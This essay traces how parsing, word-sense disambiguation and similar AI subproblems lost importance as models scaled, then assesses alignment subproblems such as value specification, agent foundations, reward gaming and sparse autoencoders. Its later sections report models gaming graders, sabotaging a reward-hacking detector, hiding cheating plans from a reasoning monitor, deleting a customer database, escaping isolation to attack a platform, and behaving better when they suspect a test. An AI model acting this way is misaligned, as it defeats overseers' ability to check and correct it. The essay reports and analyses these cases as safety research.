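The essay contains no measurements, and it is too sweeping in places. Sutton writes that building in knowledge "always helps in the short term", but the disambiguator of 2005 didn't help translation. His emphasis on computation also leaves out how much depended on data, such as recordings transcribed by people. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025) summarises his position that today's language models can't learn on the job, so scaling them up won't be enough without a new design.

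The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to the essay within a week. *A Better Lesson* argued that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere rather than disappeared. The image networks of the time were convolutional, so their designers had built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. People also chose the rest of the network's structure, the training procedure and the data. One network Brooks described mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, but the network hadn't learned how the colours in a camera image relate to the real colours of things. Engineers could fix this with a huge set of labelled photographs, but Brooks considered that "just as much building knowledge in" as programming it directly. He wanted researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including the electricity.

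Six years later, Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, accepted that dropping phonemes from speech systems and line-finding from vision systems had been critical to their success. He added that engineers still design the input processing by hand. In a typical speech system, a program cuts the sound into short frames and splits each frame into frequency bands before the network receives it. These techniques came from telephone engineers, who had worked out which parts of a signal a listener needs.

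Sutton and Brooks agree on more than their titles suggest. Brooks is right that much of the human work moved into data, labels and network design. But the usefulness of some of the structure he defended depends on scale. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested an image transformer that mostly lacked the built-in assumptions of convolutional networks. It did worse than those networks when trained on about 1.3 million photographs and slightly better when trained on 300 million. Language models also weaken his point about labels, because most of their training text needs no labels.

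A forum post, *The 'Bitter Lesson' is Wrong*, objects that researchers abandon an aid as soon as scaling alone matches it, when they could combine the two. Practical sorting programs, for example, use a fast general method but switch to a simpler one for short lists. Whether a combination helps depends on G(*s*) at large *s*, which varies from case to case. Look-ahead search still added a great deal to a strong Go network, while training on parse trees added almost nothing to RoBERTa.

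### Scores, contests and careers

In 1985 Allen Sears managed a small speech recognition budget at DARPA, the US defence research agency, and needed to show quickly what the money was buying. According to Koch and Peterson, who interviewed 45 people from across the history of AI, he proposed a contest in which teams would compete for the highest accuracy on recordings they had not seen before. The winner would get the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. At the first contest, in 1987, a statistical system from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach won decisively.

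The format spread to other parts of AI under the name of benchmarking. DARPA now chose the problems and decided how to divide them into smaller tasks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes this as a move from grand claims about general intelligence to concrete learning problems.

Sears's contest scored the transcribed words, which were close to what users wanted, but much of language research scored intermediate stages. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language-processing researchers. One recalled that after the release of the Penn Treebank in 1993, "the climb started". Another called part-of-speech tagging a hill that people climbed for about 20 years. A third said that the typical paper has to "get another 2%" and a boldface entry in the results table. The same researcher said that DARPA had funded wild ideas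 in its early days without asking for deliverables, but after 2001 wanted to see the metrics every year.

A research group that scores an intermediate stage can show steady progress for years without finding out whether the end task has improved. The clearest example is word alignment, where few papers reported any translation results. Users would have noticed whether the end task had improved, but parsers had no users outside the field. One interviewee said that nobody ever went to "parser.yahoo.com" to run a parser on something.

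Researchers' careers depended on these scores. Koch and Peterson argue that when a paper's importance rests on beating the best existing score, the safest choice is to make a small improvement to the current best method. They describe the deep learning era, but interviews by Gururaja and colleagues suggest that language researchers had long faced a similar incentive.

Changing direction also had drawbacks. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed 5,359 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences between 2003 and 2012, and scored how closely each person's new papers resembled their earlier ones from 0 to 100. After deep learning took off, a similarity score ten points higher was associated with about 0.3 more papers a year at those conferences, but also with a citation rank about two percentile points lower. Before then, similarity had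 no clear relation to citations. Researchers who had been more successful adapted more slowly. These are correlations, and the study covers machine learning in general, but they fit the idea that continuing with similar work kept people productive while that work was losing influence.

Benchmarks may also have hidden how a component's benefit changed with scale. According to Koch and Peterson, machine learning papers once commonly included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. Tables of final scores largely replaced these curves. Comparing the curves for a system with and without a parser would show whether the parser helped less as the training data grew, but a table gives only one point on each curve.

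However, benchmarks also did a lot to correct the field's mistakes. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* says of them, "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." The ImageNet contest persuaded vision researchers to give up hand-designed features, and the yearly translation evaluations showed that systems without parsers could win. Some of the researchers who spoke to Gururaja and colleagues credited benchmarks with moving the field on from elegant techniques that performed poorly. So the trouble came mainly from benchmarking the intermediate stages, and much less from the use of benchmarks in general.

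Even a good end-task score can lead researchers to neglect something important, because a contest tests every method with the data and computers available at the time. Methods that need more data or faster computers do badly and lose their funding. Some interviewees blamed this for the decline of neural networks until about 2011.

### What researchers believed

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked language-processing researchers whether they agreed with a series of statements and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022). The results cover 327 people who had each published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years.

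| Statement (shortened) | Agreed (%) | Average prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field | 17 | 47 |
| Explicit linguistic structure, such as word senses or syntax, will be necessary for some important problems | 50 | 31–38 |
| Strong built-in assumptions designed by experts will be necessary for some important problems | 51 | 32–39 |
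| The field focuses too much on scale | 72 | 58 |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88 | 65 |

The predictions for linguistic structure and expert design are ranges because Michael and colleagues report only that people underestimated support for such views by 12 to 19 points. The 30-point error on scaling was the largest in the survey.

The scaling statement is easy to reject because it covers practically every important problem and allows only established techniques. The statement about linguistic structure is easy to accept because it would be true if even one important problem required such structure. Developers have also added new training methods since 2022, so some of the 83 percent who rejected the scaling statement may turn out to be right. Still, half of the researchers surveyed expected that future systems would need something like a parser or a list of word senses,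 years after the leading systems had stopped using them.

The survey gives little support for the idea that conformity was to blame. Respondents greatly overestimated their colleagues' enthusiasm for scale and underestimated their attachment to linguistic structure. Those who believed in structure therefore held to that view even though they probably thought it was less popular than it was. On benchmarks, by contrast, nearly nine in ten disliked the field's priorities and underestimated how many others did too. This is what one would expect if incentives kept the practice going.

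The sample was small, about 5 percent of those eligible, and included too many Americans and probably too many Twitter users. It also can't show what researchers believed in the 1990s, when they made most of the choices in question.

ChatGPT came out five months after the survey closed. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Quanta Magazine that many of the problems people were working on "just disappeared" in a day. Tom McCoy, a linguist at Yale, said ChatGPT eliminated "entire types of research", whereas a rival's paper would normally have eliminated one project. GPT-3 had already given Callison-Burch a similar feeling, because it seemed that he could use it to reproduce in a month what had taken a doctoral student five years.

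Some of the interviews help explain why so few people saw this coming. Liam Dugan, then a new doctoral student, read the survey at a conference and thought people who expected scaling to produce general intelligence sounded "like nutcases". Sam Bowman, who co-wrote the survey, recalled that the industry groups behind much of the early scaling work had never been close to academic researchers, and that the two sides weren't talking much. Seniority may also have mattered. When Ray Mooney's reading group discussed the transformer paper in 2017, his student Nazneen Rajani remembers, he was unimpressed, while the students thought it looked like a turning point. That is one person's memory, but it fits Bao and colleagues' finding that successful researchers adapted more slowly.

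Not everyone accepts that the field was wrong. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen doesn't think anyone has solved the problem of language, and Emily Bender considers the shift towards chatbots a dead end. Language models still make mistakes with rare word senses, for example, but these mistakes don't show that a separate component would fix them.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

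All of these explanations come from people who already know how things turned out. The Quanta interviews date from 2025, and someone who remembers doubting the old approach may have doubted it less at the time. Sutton's essay has the same weakness, since he picked his four examples after general methods had won in all of them.

The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Parsing and Cyc attract attention because so much work went into them and later systems did without it. Nobody has compiled a complete list of the subproblems AI researchers worked on and how each turned out. If later systems bypassed 20 of them, the researchers' judgment was rather good if they had seriously pursued 200, but terrible if they had pursued only 25. Even counting the subproblems would be hard, because one person might count a dozen where another counts one.

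Looking only at failures also makes it difficult to tell which causes mattered. Next-word prediction became the basis of today's language models, although it had much in common with the subproblems that failed. It was a stage in a pipeline, and researchers scored it in isolation, by perplexity, where large improvements brought only small ones in speech recognition. Its hard cases required knowledge of the world, as did those in word-sense disambiguation. The main difference seems to be how it responded to scale. Any text supplies training examples for predicting words, so systems could acquire the missing knowledge by training on the task itself, whereas labelled word senses were far too scarce for that. In Och's tests, translation kept improving as the language model's training text grew. This suggests that the response to scale was the most important of the causes, though the comparison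 covers only a few cases.

The researchers' choices may also have been reasonable given the computers they had. The statistical method that won the 1987 speech contest had existed since the 1960s. John Makhoul, who worked on BBN's system, told Koch and Peterson that linguists used to dismiss it as "dumb engineering", largely because computers were too slow and data too scarce for it to work well. In 1989, Yann LeCun built a network with nearly the same design as AlexNet, but it had about 10,000 parameters compared with AlexNet's 60 million, and the design took another 23 years to win.

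This is a good reason to have worked on parsers and disambiguators, but a weaker reason to have called them essential. Researchers could have checked much earlier whether disambiguation helped a complete translation system. The small 1991 pilot study didn't need a supercomputer, yet the next serious test came only in 2005. Och presented his results the same year, and from then on it was harder to argue that nobody could have known. But few universities could have trained a language model on as much text as Google did, and a doctoral student could still build a parser.

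## Alignment subproblems whose standing has changed

AI alignment is a much younger field than language processing, so it is too early to judge most of its subproblems. But some have already gained or lost importance, largely because language models differ from the systems that early alignment researchers expected.

### Writing down human values

Those researchers expected that somebody would have to specify a powerful AI's goal formally, and that the specification would leave something out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the best-known example in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in 2007. He imagined a device that brings about any outcome its user specifies. A fire has trapped the user's mother in a building. The device doesn't accept English, so the user asks it to increase her distance from the centre of the building. The gas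 main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Cyc's staff had similarly kept finding exceptions when they tried to describe a doctor asking a question. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

The claim was that a safe AI needs a specification of human values, which would be very hard to produce. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warned that a superintelligent machine would follow its program even if the program poorly matched what its designers intended, as it might. MIRI's researchers compared specifying values to recognising cats, where nobody can write down the rule but a program can learn it from examples. They didn't propose to write the values out by hand, but they expected learning them to be hard too.

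Language models learned a good deal about human values from ordinary text. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 moral scenarios, and its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. The people were largely American, so the match may be worse elsewhere.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI's researchers should now consider alignment easier than they had thought. He agreed that they had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, and had always expected further difficulty in making it care. But he thought they had also worried about a third problem, obtaining a function that people could consult about the value of any outcome. An AI that merely understood human values would not provide one, because it might lie or stay silent. Barnett thought GPT-4 did more than understand them, since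 anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get an answer about as sensible as a person's.

Barnett suspected MIRI had expected machines to understand language only shortly before they became dangerous, too late to use the ability for alignment. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". People who called language AI-complete made much the same assumption. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect models to handle language as well as GPT-4 does before they could match people at science.

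Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the argument. In a note added to the 2007 essay in May 2024, he wrote that its point was the complexity of what an AI would have to want, not what a superintelligence could predict. On this view, getting a system to describe human values well is easier than getting it to adopt them, which nobody knows how to do.

Bensinger expected the second part to be harder because an AI with the wrong goal need not make mistakes that training could correct, whereas an AI with false beliefs about chemistry or economics will keep making them. Suppose developers want an AI to value diamonds, but its actual goal is to calculate digits of pi. If it works out that making diamonds will get it through training, it will behave just as they hope. Other participants objected that developers penalise bad behaviour as well as bad predictions, so training corrects goals too.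 That is true of any goal that affects behaviour during training, but the goal in Bensinger's example doesn't.

A more technical reply concerns how briefly someone could specify a goal to a system that already understands the world. Better understanding makes human values quicker to specify, but it does the same for other goals, and training may settle on whichever goal is simplest among those that produce good behaviour. Another critic remarked that one could also phone a stranger and ask what is good, and nobody thinks this solves part of alignment. This comparison is a little unfair to Barnett, since a stranger can't read everything an AI is working on or answer thousands of questions about it.

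Barnett seems right on the narrow historical point. The device in the story killed the mother because its user couldn't express an ordinary wish, and today's language models seldom fail in that way. Knowledge of ordinary human judgments was needed and arrived as a by-product. But a model that judges ordinary outcomes sensibly may not do so when another AI searches for outcomes it will rate highly. Researchers also still dispute whether an AI can be made to care, and GPT-4's answers to moral questions are weak evidence either way.

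### A theory of ideal agents

MIRI's main research programme from 2013 was agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and choose. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explained that they had selected problems that people could start on at once, that few others were studying, that mattered specifically for safety, and that nobody could safely leave to an AI. They ruled out vision and language on the last criterion because they expected a capable AI to improve those abilities by itself.

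Soares and Fallenstein took the theory of computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because a position doesn't dictate the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, a search through the whole tree of moves and replies. No computer could finish that search, but it made clear what a practical program was approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of understanding of general intelligence. Where mistakes could be fatal, they wrote, it was "crucial that certain theoretical insights come first".

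One of their problems was logical uncertainty. Fallenstein, in *Beneficial Smarter-than-human Intelligence*, pointed out that standard probability theory handles uncertainty about the physical world but assumes that the reasoner knows every logical fact. If A logically implies B, the theory requires

P(B) ≥ P(A)

Under probability theory, a reasoner who is certain of the axioms must give every theorem a probability of 1, even if nobody has proved it, because all theorems follow from the axioms. The claim that the 10^100th decimal digit of pi is a 7 must therefore get a probability of either 0 or 1, but someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly say 10 percent. An AI would face the same difficulty when it tried to predict the behavior of a program, such as a modified version of itself, without running it.

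In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI found an answer called logical induction. They treated probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays one dollar if someone proves the statement. A method of setting prices passes their test if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. For example, if the prices of statements like "this digit of pi is 7" stayed well away from 10 cents for distant digits, a simple trader could exploit the error repeatedly, so the prices must settle near 10 cents. The researchers' algorithm passes the test but is far too slow to use.

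In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) called this result "at least a clue" to why people sensibly say "probably" in mathematics. He described the aim of such work as "deconfusion", or becoming able to think about a subject without talking nonsense. He didn't expect anyone to learn directly from the solutions how to build an aligned AI. This made the dependency claim much harder to test, because an ablation can't measure a gain in clarity. Soares accepted that the case for the work rested mostly on abstract argument, with little support from demonstrations.

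By then MIRI had also started an engineering programme to find a replacement for the training method behind neural networks that would produce systems people could understand from the start. In December 2020 Soares reported that this programme had "largely failed". MIRI (2024) says it began cutting its alignment research at about that time. In 2023 it turned mainly to policy and public communication, aiming for an international halt to work on smarter-than-human AI. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, dissented in MIRI's announcement, arguing that research was still what the organisation did best. In mid-2024 MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team because Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected significant results in time.

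So MIRI's leaders gave up the progress claim and kept something close to the necessity claim. Language models became powerful without a theory of ideal agents, but this doesn't refute the necessity claim, because Soares and Fallenstein had warned in 2014 that developers might build general AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. Refuting it would take a superintelligent system that was built without the theory and that people had good reason to trust, and no such system exists.

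When the forum post *MIRI's technical research agenda* announced the agenda, a commenter objected that safety theory would have to develop alongside capable systems, and that even a primitive prototype would be immensely valuable. The objection has held up fairly well. For instance, most of what researchers know about reward gaming comes from experiments on working models.

Several former members of MIRI's team, including Garrabrant, are continuing the work at an organisation called Resolution. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen argues that engineers in most fields can reason precisely about situations they have never tested, while AI developers can't. A theory, he says, would let them ask how an AI will behave after it has learned a great deal, modified itself and dealt with other agents. He thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon,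 and he gives higher priority to delaying it.

The Resolution team hopes that AI will speed up its research. Current models are extremely good at proving theorems, but they must be given a theorem to prove. Soares wrote in 2018 that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and the field still struggles to do this. According to *Deconfusion*, a statement of the case from the research group Dovetail, people in agent foundations have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable, but are too confused to define them. It is too early to assign agent foundations to any of the four outcomes.

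### The list of 2016

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues took a more practical approach in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They described five problems that researchers could study in existing machine learning systems, using a cleaning robot as the example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to (a side effect), or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it (reward gaming). It might throw away someone's phone because its owners couldn't check every decision (scalable oversight). It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or apply habits learned in an office to a factory floor (distributional shift, a change in conditions between training and use).

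Side effects have faded as a separate subject. Researchers looked for a general penalty that would discourage unwanted changes without a list of them. In a method by Alexander Turner and colleagues, an agent that takes action *a* receives

reward − (λ/*n*) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(*a*) − Qᵢ(do nothing)|

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could then pursue the *i*th of *n* other goals, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Breaking the vase changes how well it could pursue any goal that involves the vase, so it loses reward. Language models already know that people dislike broken vases, and their developers rarely use such penalties. But knowing this doesn't always prevent the damage. In July 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to change nothing.

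Research on safe exploration faded for a different reason. Developers mostly train their systems in simulations or on isolated computers, where a bad experiment does little harm, but this works only while the systems stay isolated.

Ordinary training on broad data solved much of the problem of distributional shift as a by-product. A standard image network and CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that learned from 400 million captioned pictures, both recognised 76.2 percent of ImageNet's photographs. On sketches of the same kinds of object, the standard network got 25.2 percent right and CLIP got 60.2 percent. Some of the problem remains, since people still find unusual prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

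Part of the scalable oversight problem has been absorbed into ordinary AI development, but the problem has also grown. In 2016 the difficulty was that people couldn't feasibly judge everything a system did. Developers now routinely train chatbots using a second model, called a reward model, that predicts which answers people would prefer. The harder difficulty is that people can't reliably judge work beyond their own ability. In a 2024 experiment, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they hadn't read. The participants got 60 percent right without help, and 88 percent after reading a debate between two language models that had the text. But the debaters could quote the passage that settled the question, and many hard questions have no such passage.

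### Reward gaming

Reward gaming is the subproblem that has grown most in importance. The usual example in 2016 was an OpenAI agent playing a boat-racing game. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it scored about 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. The behavior was funny and harmless, like that of the EURISKO rule that added its own name to the list of discoverers.

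Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect in language models in 2022. They let one large reward model stand in for people's true preferences and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then had a language model write many answers, and picked the one that an imitation scored highest. The true score approximately followed

R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* measures how far this selection moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and then falls, even though the imitation's score keeps rising. Larger imitations generally allowed a higher peak. This bears directly on Barnett's argument, because it shows how a function that judges typical answers well can fail once someone optimises against it.

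Reward gaming became a practical problem when developers began training models heavily on tasks that a program can grade, such as coding. In June 2025 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had gamed its score in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of research engineering tasks. In one case, o3 was asked to make a program faster but instead found and returned the correct answer that the grading program had already computed. On a broader set of tasks the rate was under 1 percent, probably in part because o3 couldn't see the scoring code there.

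METR also asked o3 whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, and it answered no all ten times. This is a mild case of what Yudkowsky and Bensinger had predicted, a system that knows what people want but does something else. The result doesn't show that o3 had a hidden long-term goal, because training had rewarded high scores, and a habit of getting them by any available route would explain it.

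In November 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tests also began to misbehave in other ways. They had taught it about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. When they asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward gaming, it tried to sabotage the tool 12 percent of the time. Most of the wider misbehaviour went away when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, although it still cheated.

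Developers can reduce particular kinds of gaming. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that, on tasks prone to such shortcuts, its Claude 4 models took them 65 percent less often than their predecessor. But some obvious remedies backfire. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to read another's written reasoning, which often contained explicit plans to cheat. When they penalised the second model for writing such plans, it learned to cheat without writing them down.

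The most serious known case came in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The case also makes safe exploration look less obsolete, because the isolation that had made experiments low-risk failed.

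Paul Christiano, who helped write the 2016 list and develop training from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia, he was concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. There is now strong evidence that models do this. That it will lead to a takeover is a forecast, which depends on how far the behaviour generalises and whether developers can contain the models that show it.

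Parsers became less useful as models grew, but this subproblem has become more pressing, because more capable models are better at finding flaws in how they are graded. Developers may still solve it through ordinary improvements to training, without a separate component.

### Sparse autoencoders and the pragmatic turn

If an AI could behave well while pursuing some other goal, as in Bensinger's example, then watching its behaviour would not be enough to tell what its goal is. This is a large part of the case for reverse-engineering networks, which means studying a model's internal states to work out what it computes. This is difficult because a model represents more concepts than it has units, so a single unit usually responds to many unrelated things.

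Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these concepts. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, describe them as a way to find interpretable features without labelled examples. In the basic version, a small extra network takes a vector *x* from inside the model and computes

*f* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*)
*x̂* = *Vf* + *c*

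The list *f* holds one number for each feature, and is much longer than *x*. Training adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ · Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

The first term is small when the features reconstruct *x* accurately, and the second is small when few features are active. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to say what it represents. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from one of its Claude models. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude brought up the bridge in nearly every answer. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had two main goals that year, one of which was to apply the technique to larger models.

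In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders helped with anything practical. They tried to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 of a different kind, which included unfamiliar tricks for evading safeguards and harmless requests about harmful text, such as finding synonyms for its words. The team expected sparse autoencoders to do well here because a detector that used a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

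A simple linear probe on the model's ordinary internal states ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one with probability 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new kinds. The best single feature from an autoencoder couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, and they also worked on similar prompts, but they did distinctly worse on the new kinds.

Smith and colleagues found part of the reason by training the probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction *x̂* instead of *x*. The probe's score dropped by only 0.002 on similar prompts but by 0.048 on new prompts, because the autoencoder had discarded information that mattered mainly for the new prompts. Further training on conversations reduced the second drop only to 0.039.

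The features did help the team notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a detector could have succeeded by looking for question marks. The team fixed this before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) obtained similar benefits with simpler methods and found no clear advantage for autoencoders across a wide range of detection tasks. They write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results had "initially tricked" them, but the improvements disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong alternative. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Neel Nanda of DeepMind worked on both.

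Carpuat and Wu ran their similar test of word-sense disambiguation only after researchers had worked on the problem for decades. DeepMind ran its test within about two years of the papers that made sparse autoencoders popular, and the team gave the technique lower priority in response.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that one task can't settle the matter. Harmful intent may not correspond to a few simple concepts in the model. A probe also needs labelled examples of what it should detect, so it can't find a problem nobody has thought of. Sparse autoencoders might find such problems. Auditing exercises, in which one team hides a flaw in a model for others to find, are a fairer test of that ability.

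In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda and colleagues, recommended the team's new approach of starting from a problem that matters for safety, measuring progress on a concrete task, and trying the simplest methods first. The team had already used this approach to investigate reports that models resisted being shut down. The researchers read a model's reasoning, varied its instructions, and found that it had been confused about which instruction took priority. The resistance disappeared when they made clear that shutdown came first. In January 2026, DeepMind reported that it now used probes to help detect misuse of Gemini, its main model. It had to redesign the probes because earlier ones failed on very long inputs, so the near-perfect scores of 2025 had somewhat overstated how well probes worked.

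Other researchers still want to understand networks fully. Leo Gao replied to the DeepMind team within days, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, that the programme was not dead. He argued that someone who knows how a mechanism works can predict what it will do in new situations, while someone who has only tested its behaviour can't. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had just trained small language models in which nearly all the connections were zero. The parts responsible for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right mark, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar quality, and small enough for a person to trace. But these models took 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones, so nobody could build a leading model this way.

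Anthropic has used sparse autoencoder features to examine models before release. In September 2025, its researchers found features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 related to the suspicion that a situation was a test. When they suppressed these features, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests that some of its good behaviour in tests depended on recognising that it was being tested. In April 2026, Anthropic used similar tools on Claude Mythos Preview and reported signs of concealment and strategic thinking that early versions of the model had not always put into words. Probes trained on known examples are least suited to discoveries like these, though neither case shows that simpler methods would have missed the problem.

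Sparse autoencoders may therefore turn out to be a temporary aid, or a modest but lasting tool for exploration. The larger claim, that people must understand a network's workings before they can trust it, is still untested. In April 2025 Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, gave a date as Lenat had, setting the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Checking whether Anthropic has met that goal would require a list of the problems its models actually have, which no one has.

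## Whether the record carries over to alignment

The history of parsing, word senses and hand-written knowledge suggests an argument for doubting the choices that alignment researchers are making now:

1. AI researchers chose intermediate subproblems mainly by theory, meaning that they reasoned about what the end task would require.
2. Their choices were often wrong.
3. Alignment researchers choose subproblems in the same way.
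4. Their choices therefore deserve low confidence.

The word "often" is the weakest part of the argument, because nobody has counted the subproblems that AI researchers chose well. Researchers also chose look-ahead search in games based on theory, and it is still useful. But the argument doesn't depend on an exact failure rate. Lenat made a detailed and plausible case for Cyc, and he was still wrong.

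The comparison is fair for much of alignment research. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) plans to sketch arguments that an AI system is safe, look for gaps in them, and turn many of those gaps into well-defined problems in existing fields. These subproblems come from a theory of what safety requires, much as the stages of a language-processing pipeline came from a theory of what understanding a sentence requires.

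Researchers who accept the conclusion still have to choose what to work on. They have reason to doubt a decision to ignore a problem as well as a decision to work on one, because AI researchers made both kinds of mistake. People in alignment give conflicting advice. Some favor problems that current models make measurable, some favor hard problems that most researchers avoid, and some favor building AI systems that can do the research.

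### Problems that researchers can measure now

Google DeepMind's interpretability team based its advice on its own mistake in 2024, when it judged sparse autoencoders largely by how accurately they reconstructed a model's internal states. The team now says it is unclear how to interpret that measure, because nobody knew how low the error had to be for the technique to be useful. The team learned far more from testing the technique on practical tasks.

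That is why the team now wants researchers to measure progress on a concrete task that stands in for a larger safety goal. If success on the task wouldn't make them believe they are closer to the goal, they need a different task. The team aims to find out within about two weeks whether an exploratory project is working.

One of its main examples is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved better when it suspected a test. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to zero. When researchers subtracted the difference between its internal states on two contrasting prompts, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, and the researchers' understanding of the model's internal workings was very incomplete.

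Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, went further and advised people to assume that detailed reverse-engineering will not work. They compared a large model to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing every molecule. A leading model takes up terabytes, and they doubted anyone could explain its behaviour in a paragraph. If someone could, a much smaller model would probably have been enough. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, where the risks often are.

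They also listed methods that looked promising and then disappointed. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a model's answer, but in a 2020 test the maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random numbers. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on another dataset it responded to different kinds. DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, but those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

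This list is more persuasive than the argument from size, because an engineer doesn't need to explain a whole model to learn why it failed in one case. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather look for patterns across many neurons, an approach that Hendrycks helped develop. The Sonnet 4.5 result supports that approach, since the difference between two prompts is a pattern of that kind. DeepMind's team is less dismissive of full reverse-engineering and calls it "one bet among several".

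The team also warns that a stand-in task can mislead. A lie detector that works only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss a model that lies more carefully.

### The streetlight objection

In December 2024 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued that the field already favored tractable problems too strongly. *The Field of AI Alignment* compares alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. On this view, advising researchers to work on whatever they can measure makes that bias worse.

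Wentworth explains the preference partly by selection. In his example, Alice works on getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when its answers can't be trusted. After a few months she correctly sees that she has made no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He gets some small results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. If this happens across a field, most of the researchers who remain will be like Bob, whether or not debate matters.

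A third researcher, Carol, notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it. She wonders whether the problem could be solved without relying on accurate sensors, can't see where to begin, and returns to an easier version. She then justifies the choice, for example by saying that future AI systems will deal with the hard part.

Wentworth assumes that most alignment research is like this rather than trying to prove it, and says that answering every researcher's defence would take hundreds of pages. The selection mechanism is plausible, though, and a similar one helps explain why language researchers spent so long raising scores for parsing and tagging. His remedy, recruiting people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, has less support. He bases it on his experience that physicists quickly see ways to approach the hard problems.

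Cyc doesn't fit this view well. Lenat spent nearly forty years on what he believed was the hard central problem of AI, while most of the field worked on easier ones. The problem was hard, but people didn't need to solve it by hand. Difficulty may therefore be no better a guide to importance than ease of measurement.

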